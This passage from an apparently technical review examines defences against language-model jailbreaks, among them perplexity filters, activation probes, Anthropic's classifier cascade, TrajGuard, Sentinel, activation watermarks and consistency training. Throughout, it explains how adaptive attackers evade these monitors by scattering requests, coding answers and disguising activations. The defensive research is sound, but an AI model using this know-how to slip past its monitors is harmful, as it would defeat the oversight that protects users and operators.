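The published figures are compatible with readability having no visible effect on disguise, and also with it making disguise a good deal harder. If gibberish prompts adapted to the probe in the same way also had a block rate of 0% on Vicuna, preparation would explain the whole difference. But if adapted gibberish had a block rate of 10% on Llama-2, compared with 49% for readable text, readability would have made disguise a good deal harder on that model.

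The experiment also did not vary how fluent the prompts had to be. Alotaibi and Ahmed built fluency into the way the attacker composed prompts, and left perplexity out of the attacker's objective to avoid entangling the attack with the filter they were testing. That choice suited their study of how safeguards fail together, but without results under looser and stricter fluency limits, we can't use their data to estimate how much staying readable restricts the attacker.

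### The missing comparison

An experiment could isolate the effect of readability by varying only the perplexity ceiling. Red teams at companies that build monitors already have what they need to run it. The table outlines one version.

| Part of the experiment | Setting |
|---|---|
| Model, harmful requests, search method and budget | The same throughout |
| Maximum prompt length | The same throughout |
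| Monitors | Frozen, with thresholds set beforehand at 1% false positives |
| Perplexity ceiling | None, 1,000, 200 or 50 |
| Latent-space monitor | None, probe, anomaly detector or both |
| Results | Recall, attack success rate and answer quality |

The perplexity ceiling should apply to a sliding window rather than to the average over the whole prompt. The length limit prevents the attacker from making up for a strict ceiling by writing more. The activation monitors should stay frozen between runs, because a retrained probe might catch more attacks for reasons unrelated to readability.

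Runs without a latent-space monitor are needed because a stricter perplexity ceiling can make jailbreaks less likely to work even when they don't have to disguise their activations, as Boreiko and colleagues found. These invented attack success rates show how to separate that effect from the ceiling's effect on disguise.

| | No ceiling | Ceiling of 50 | Share of successes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
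| No latent-space monitor | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| Probe, if readability doesn't affect disguise | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| Probe, if readability limits disguise | 60% | 30% | 50% |

The perplexity ceiling removes a tenth of successful attacks when there is no activation probe. If it also removes a tenth when the probe is in place, staying readable makes jailbreaks harder to write without making their activations harder to disguise. If it removes half, the extra loss comes from having to satisfy both the ceiling and the probe with the same words.

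Recall at a 1% false positive rate would show this more directly, if researchers calculate it only on prompts that would get a harmful answer from the unprotected model. Otherwise, recall could count blocked prompts that would have failed even without the monitor. Fewer prompts will qualify as the ceiling becomes stricter, so researchers should report the number of prompts used for each recall figure.

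All the runs also need to use the same measure of a harmful answer. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automatic graders on the same human-labelled answers and notes that they define success differently. A yes-or-no grade would hide gradual losses, so the researchers should score how useful each answer is. Disguising a model's activations can make it less competent. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, a model with disguised activations still wrote database queries, but more of them were wrong. A search under a strict ceiling might likewise succeed only by accepting vaguer answers.

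Running the whole experiment at several compute budgets would help distinguish a slow search from a real limit. Checking perplexity should use little compute, or that compute should be counted separately. Boreiko and colleagues chose a bigram table partly because scoring every draft with a large language model could use so much compute that attacks would fail for that reason alone, which would look like robustness. If the perplexity ceiling has less effect as the budget grows, the filter mostly delays attackers. That delay is still useful to an operator who can notice repeated attempts and close the account.

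Each combination also needs repeated runs. When Cardoso and colleagues started the same search several times from the same text, the activations it reached typically differed by 20% of the reference maximum. Alotaibi and Ahmed's 300 attempts on unprotected Vicuna succeeded 74% of the time (95% confidence interval from 69% to 79%). Two such rates would have to differ by about seven points before chance became an unlikely explanation, although comparing results request by request could reveal smaller effects. Running 100 requests three times each for all 16 combinations would take 4,800 attempts at each budget.

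If recall rose steadily as the ceiling became stricter, an operator would have reason to keep a perplexity filter even if it rarely raised an alarm, and perhaps to lower its threshold and accept a few more false positives. If recall rose for the probe but not for the anomaly detector, the operator would have reason to pair the filter with the probe. A rise that persisted at every budget would be good evidence of a real limit, though a better search method could still overturn that conclusion.

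## What defenders add when both monitors can miss

Perplexity filters and prompt-time probes both classify a prompt before the model has written anything. Operators can also check the answer, either alone or together with the prompt, or build a monitor that relies on information kept secret from attackers. Developers can also retrain the model so that rewording a request changes the model's activations less. Each of these defenses adds false refusals, delay or computation, and only some have been tested against attackers who adapted to them.

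### Judging the prompt and answer together

Anthropic protects its Claude models with guard models trained to recognise help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The version it published in 2025 used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past this pair by scattering a request through a longer prompt, or by having the model answer in coded language.

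Both tricks tend to make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of a set of hard science questions right, but only 32% and 49% under two such attacks. The gap between those two figures worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that lower accuracy less.

The researchers replaced the prompt classifier and the answer classifier with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then keeps checking the prompt and answer together as the model writes. A coded answer may look harmless by itself, but the classifier can usually recognize it from the prompt that set up the code.

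To compare the systems, Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 for one approach that would work on eight forbidden questions. It classed an approach as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers, and four of them worked on all eight questions. They found two in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier. One of the two worked on all eight questions, and the tester who found it reported spending 100 hours on it.

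The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the pair it replaced, because a larger model now read every answer.

### Why escalation allows a looser threshold

To reduce computation, the researchers first score every exchange with a monitor that uses less computing power than the classifier. Only suspicious exchanges go on to the classifier, which decides whether to refuse. A false alarm from the first monitor therefore uses some extra computing power but doesn't turn away a user.

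In the final system, the first stage sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second check, and the system refuses 0.05%. Of a million exchanges, about 55,000 are checked again and 500 are refused. If the first stage refused everything it flagged, it would refuse all 55,000, so its threshold would have to be set to flag far fewer exchanges. The table shows the effect, using Anthropic's rates for harmless traffic and invented rates for jailbreaks.

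| Arrangement | Harmless exchanges refused | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone, strict threshold | 0.05% | 60% |
| First stage alone, loose threshold | 5.5% | 95% |
| Loose first stage, then a second stage that refuses 95% of the jailbreaks it receives | 0.05% | 90% |

The second stage can't catch a jailbreak that the first stage let through, so the whole system's recall can't exceed the first stage's. The entropy gate for guard models had the same weakness.

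Anthropic's first cascade used a small classifier followed by one about three times its size. Around 10% of traffic reached the larger classifier. The cascade, newer models and more efficient software together made the system 5.4 times cheaper to run than the exchange classifier. The small classifier accounted for 77% of the remaining cost because it processed all traffic.

### A probe that scores every token

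The final system replaces that small classifier with a linear probe on activations that the protected model already computes. For example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's open 27-billion-parameter Gemma model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate 4-billion-parameter Gemma model would need about 8 billion.

The probe scores each token, so a single odd token could set off an alarm. To prevent this, the researchers averaged the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training. Suppose the threshold is 0 and harmless tokens score −1. One stray token with a score of 10 brings the average of its window to (10 − 15)/16, or about −0.3, which is too low to raise an alarm. Sixteen tokens in a row that each score 1 do raise one. In deployment, the probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because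 this requires storing only one number between tokens.

Labels posed another problem. Each training exchange has one label, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to score those sentences as suspicious. The researchers instead weighted the loss at each token by the probe's own smoothed score $\bar z_t$:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell(y,\bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{\bar z_u/\tau}}.$$

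Here $\ell$ is the logistic-regression loss, $y$ is the label, and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how uneven the weights are. If one position has a smoothed score of −4 and another has 3, the first gets less than 0.1% of the weight, so in a harmful exchange the probe can score a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In an exchange that is harmless throughout, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight and a heavy penalty.

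On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe did nearly as well as the larger classifier. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time when the probe read every layer, and more often when it read fewer. The test used only fixed attacks. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

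When the probe escalates an exchange, the second stage combines both scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe gives a jailbreak a score of 4 and the classifier narrowly misses it with a score of −1, the combined score is 1.75. With a threshold of 0, the system would still refuse.

### What Anthropic's testers achieved

Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The table compares it with the earlier versions.

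| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. It refuses only one exchange in 2,000, which is slightly more than either of the two previous versions.

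Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system for prize money. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no approach that answered all eight questions in half as much detail as an unprotected model. This is the strongest result for any deployed system that uses activations.

However, the vulnerability rates are based on very few discoveries. If the final system were as easy to break as the separate classifiers, testers would be expected to find about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but by chance they would find one or none more than a tenth of the time. Anthropic also changed the payment rules and half the questions between campaigns.

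The bounty programme had missed serious problems before. Its testers also found no approach that worked on all eight questions against the two-classifier cascade, but outside experts later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The standard is also narrow, because a prompt that gets only one dangerous answer doesn't count as a high-risk vulnerability and all the questions concerned one group of weapons. Cunningham and colleagues add that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks, regardless of what the classifiers would have flagged.

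### Mixing activations with text

Combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers. On the red-teaming exchanges, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the larger classifier's was lower than that between the two classifiers' scores, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the combinations' results, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

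A study of prompt injection shows why the mixture might also help against an adaptive attacker. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (September 2026), Wen, Liu and colleagues first looked for the layer that most influences whether a model obeys an injected instruction. They took runs in which Qwen3-4B obeyed and replaced its activations, one layer at a time, with the average from runs in which it resisted. Replacements in the first half of the model changed little, but in about 90% of cases, replacements at layer 24 of 36 kept the model from obeying.

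A linear detector at layer 24 had an AUROC of 0.993 on a test that included 100 harmless questions with suspicious vocabulary, compared with 0.888 for a detector at the first layer and 0.709 for a published text classifier. The layer-24 detector caught all the attacks that replaced letters with similar-looking digits, while the first-layer detector caught only 13% of them.

The researchers then adapted the attacks to the layer-24 detector. Its recall at a 5% false positive rate fell from 1.00 to 0.48, while the text classifier's recall barely changed.

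| Monitor | Recall before adaptation | Recall after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Activation detector, layer 24 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Text classifier | 0.625 | 0.600 |

The text classifier started out much weaker than the other monitor, so its steadiness is no reason to prefer it on ordinary attacks. But it ended up ahead, and an operator who ran both would have kept at least 60% recall. If the two monitors' misses were independent, together they would have missed 21% of attacks (0.52 × 0.40) and caught 79%. Running both also means accepting both sets of false alarms, unless one monitor only sends prompts to the other for review.

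The attacker in this test adapted only to the activation detector. An attacker who adapted to both might lower both figures, as happened when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked several safeguards at once. The attacks also used machine-made suffixes, which a perplexity filter might have caught. Wen and colleagues describe their detector as a complementary signal and don't recommend relying on it alone.

### Following activations while the model answers

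A jailbreak prompt can mix its request with any amount of innocent material, but the model eventually has to write the harmful part. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, found that activations at the end of a jailbreak prompt often lay among those of harmless prompts, then moved towards those of harmful prompts as the model wrote its answer. This shift happened almost at once in Vicuna-7B but took more than 37 tokens on average in Llama-2-7B.

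Their monitor, TrajGuard, needs no training of the protected model. It fits one Gaussian to the activations of 8,000 harmless instructions and another to those of 10,000 harmful ones, at each of eight layers. For every token of the answer it calculates

$$r = d_{\text{harmless}}(h) - d_{\text{harmful}}(h),$$

where each $d$ is a Mahalanobis distance from the centre of that group. The result is positive when the activations are closer to the harmful group. TrajGuard averages $r$ over eight tokens, discarding extreme values, then averages across the layers and smooths the result again. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a language model reads the prompt and the partial answer. If this judge finds them safe, the score resets and the answer continues.

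Across twelve kinds of attack on four open models, TrajGuard stopped about 95% of attempts. It did worst on Mistral-7B, where 10% of attempts succeeded overall, and 19% of those that used ciphers or nested fiction. Qwen3Guard, one of the guard models in the comparison, let through 7% to 9%. But it checked only the prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that activations reveal more than the text of the answer.

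The judge is needed to keep false refusals low. In one test, the monitor raised false refusals by 18.4 percentage points without the judge and by 1.0 with it. In a separate test on harmless questions that sound sensitive, Vicuna already refused 37%, and TrajGuard added 1.5 points. The judge ran an average of 0.06 times per ordinary instruction and 0.47 times per sensitive-sounding question. TrajGuard's delay averaged 5.2 milliseconds per token, or 2.6 seconds over a 500-token answer, compared with 38.5 and 42.8 milliseconds per token for the two guard models.

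TrajGuard also intervenes late by design. On average, the alarm came 18 to 86 tokens into the answer, depending on the attack. A service that shows text as the model writes it would already have shown those tokens. It could hold back the latest 86 tokens, but at 50 tokens a second this would delay the text by 1.7 seconds. Nobody has tested TrajGuard against an attacker who can see its internals and adapt to them, and its developers call this an open challenge.

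Later readings have a logical limit. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, argues that if a monitor reads one layer and intervenes only when activations look unlike harmless ones, it will miss any attack whose activations stay within the harmless region, however often it checks. A November 2026 revision withdrew support for the paper's experimental results because of errors in the evaluation code, but the argument doesn't depend on those results. Nor does the argument show that such attacks exist for a given model. Taking readings during the answer helps to the extent that writing harmful content forces the activations out of the harmless region.

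### Reading several layers at once

A monitor that reads several layers may be harder for an attacker to fool than a probe at one layer. Liu, He and colleagues built a detector called Sentinel on this idea in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*. They trained a small probe at every layer and tested each one on harmful prompts reworded in different ways. Probes at neighbouring layers tended to miss the same rewordings, so the team kept only layers whose probes were accurate and differed in which rewordings they missed. For Llama-3.1-8B these were layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20. A small neural network reads the last token's activations at all the chosen layers together.

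Attacks adapted to a version of the detector that read only one layer succeeded every time. Against the full detector, the success rate never rose above 58%. Changes to the prompt that lowered the score at early layers often raised it at deeper ones, which made it harder to keep the score low at every layer.

This is good evidence that several layers are harder to evade than one, and it fits the finding that Anthropic's probe got worse when it used fewer layers. A monitor that fails up to 58% of the time is still a weak barrier by itself. The attacks used machine-made suffixes, so the test doesn't show how well a readable prompt would work.

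The researchers ran another test in which the attack also had to keep the activations close to those of a request the model refuses. The attack failed consistently, but a real attacker has no reason to accept that restriction.

Sentinel reads only the prompt and adds about 50 milliseconds. It was trained on just 1,000 descriptions of explicit images and 1,000 of ordinary home scenes, yet its accuracy on a collection of jailbreak prompts was 91%, compared with 72% for JBShield. With such narrow training data, however, it could easily have learned to detect topic or style, as earlier probes did.

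### A direction the attacker doesn't know

To evade an ordinary probe, an attacker can train another one on similar data and practise on that. Both probes will probably find much the same direction in the activations, because the direction comes from the model. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) remove this advantage by choosing the direction at random.

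The operator uses a secret key to generate a random direction $w_\ell$ at each of several layers. It then fine-tunes the model so that activations point along these directions while the model writes harmful content and away from them otherwise. An extra term in the training objective penalises changes to the model's token probabilities. To score an answer, the detector calculates

$$T = \frac{\sum_t t\,c_t}{\sum_t t}, \qquad c_t = \sum_\ell \frac{h_{\ell,t}\cdot w_\ell}{\lVert h_{\ell,t}\rVert\,\lVert w_\ell\rVert},$$

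where $t$ counts the tokens of the answer. Each $c_t$ adds up the cosines between the activations and the secret directions. Later tokens count for more because harmful answers tend to become more explicit as they go on.

An attacker who knows the method can build a copy of the monitor with a different key. But two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 1/64, so avoiding one is little evidence of avoiding the other. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed at a 1% false positive rate. One column is for attacks that weren't adapted to the monitor, and the other is for attacks adapted to a stand-in for it.

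| Monitor | Missed when the attack ignored the monitor | Missed when the attack adapted to a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary activation probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

The researchers emphasise the last column, where the watermark missed less than half as many attacks as any other monitor. The probe had the same training data and layers, so the secret key is the likely reason for the difference. But adapting to the wrong key made the attack easier to catch, and an attacker could do better by ignoring the watermark, which then missed 68% of attacks. Judged by the attacker's better option, the watermark still missed fewer attacks than the other monitors, which missed at least 88%. On three other families of attack that ignored the monitor, the watermark missed between 34% and 67%.

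Practising against several keys at once didn't help attackers much. Of 1,000 candidate prompts, 16 got harmful answers while evading four watermarks with different keys, and 6 of those 16 also evaded a watermark with a fifth key. That is about the same rate as after practising against a single key, though 16 prompts are too few for a precise estimate.

The detector needs almost no extra computing power at run time. The fine-tuning lowered scores on seven standard benchmarks by at most 2.2 points, with the largest drop in programming. Anyone who learns the key can evade the detector as they would an ordinary probe, and changing the key requires fine-tuning the model again.

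Aremu and colleagues assume that the attacker never learns whether the detector has flagged an answer. The watermark therefore suits silent monitoring, where staff review flagged conversations later and close accounts. If the service refused whenever the detector fired, the attacker would learn something about the key from each refusal. The detector also scores the whole answer, so a service would have to finish each answer before showing any of it in order to block harmful ones.

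### Training the model to undo the disguise

Activation consistency training changes how the protected model processes a jailbreak. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained five models that write out their reasoning before answering. The training data paired about 100 plain harmful requests with jailbreak versions of them. Each pair ends with the same few tokens, usually about six, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the answer. At these tokens, the training minimises

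$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\lVert h_{\ell,t}(\text{jailbreak}) - h^{\text{original}}_{\ell,t}(\text{plain request})\rVert^2,$$

where $h^{\text{original}}$ comes from an unchanged copy of the model. By the time the trained model starts its answer, a disguised request should have produced nearly the same activations as the plain one, so the model refuses it in the same way. The method can pass on only the refusals that the original model already gives. If the model would answer the plain request, matching its activations adds no protection.

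The researchers tested this against a language model they had trained to write jailbreaks for each defended model. They counted an attack as successful if any of the attacker's 40 attempts at a request worked.

| Model | Requests broken, original | Requests broken, after training | General knowledge score, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | −7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | −5.3 |
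| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | −3.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | −2.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | −5.8 |

These are large improvements against an attacker who writes in ordinary language, as the jailbreaks that pass perplexity filters do. When the researchers trained on the text of the original model's answers instead, attacks still succeeded on between 1% and 57% of requests. Models given activation training still refused at least 98% of the time when the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning that favoured compliance.

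The same method was much less effective against prompt injection. An adaptive attacker with eight attempts per example still succeeded on 37% to 96% of examples, depending on the model. The researchers also did not test attackers with direct access to the model's weights, who could search more efficiently.

The training adds no delay or computation when the model is in use, but it lowers general knowledge scores by up to eight points, which affects every user, including those who never ask anything sensitive. Anthropic's cascade, by comparison, doesn't change the model and refuses one exchange in 2,000. The general knowledge test also doesn't measure false refusals, which matter here because the training pushes some ordinary-looking prompts towards activations that lead to refusal.

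Consistency training might make a harmfulness probe more useful too. If training brings a jailbreak's activations close to those of the plain request, a probe at those tokens should give the two similar scores, and probes are good at detecting plain requests. Shah and colleagues did not test this. An operator would also have to refit the probe to the retrained model.

### Sharing one budget for false refusals

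Operators can't simply add every safeguard that catches something, because false refusals accumulate, as they did in Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-safeguard stack. A cascade avoids many of these refusals because several monitors can send exchanges to one second stage, and only that stage refuses. Each extra monitor then mainly adds computation.

A perplexity filter could be one of those monitors. Jain and colleagues' whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of traffic. If the filter flagged traffic at the same 6.3% rate and none of it overlapped with what the probe escalates, the second stage would handle about twice as many exchanges. That stage uses nearly all of the cascade's computation, so the total would roughly double, to about 7% of what the separate classifiers needed.

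The extra checks would help only with gibberish that the probe missed and the second stage could recognise. Readable jailbreaks would still reach the second stage only if the probe flagged them.
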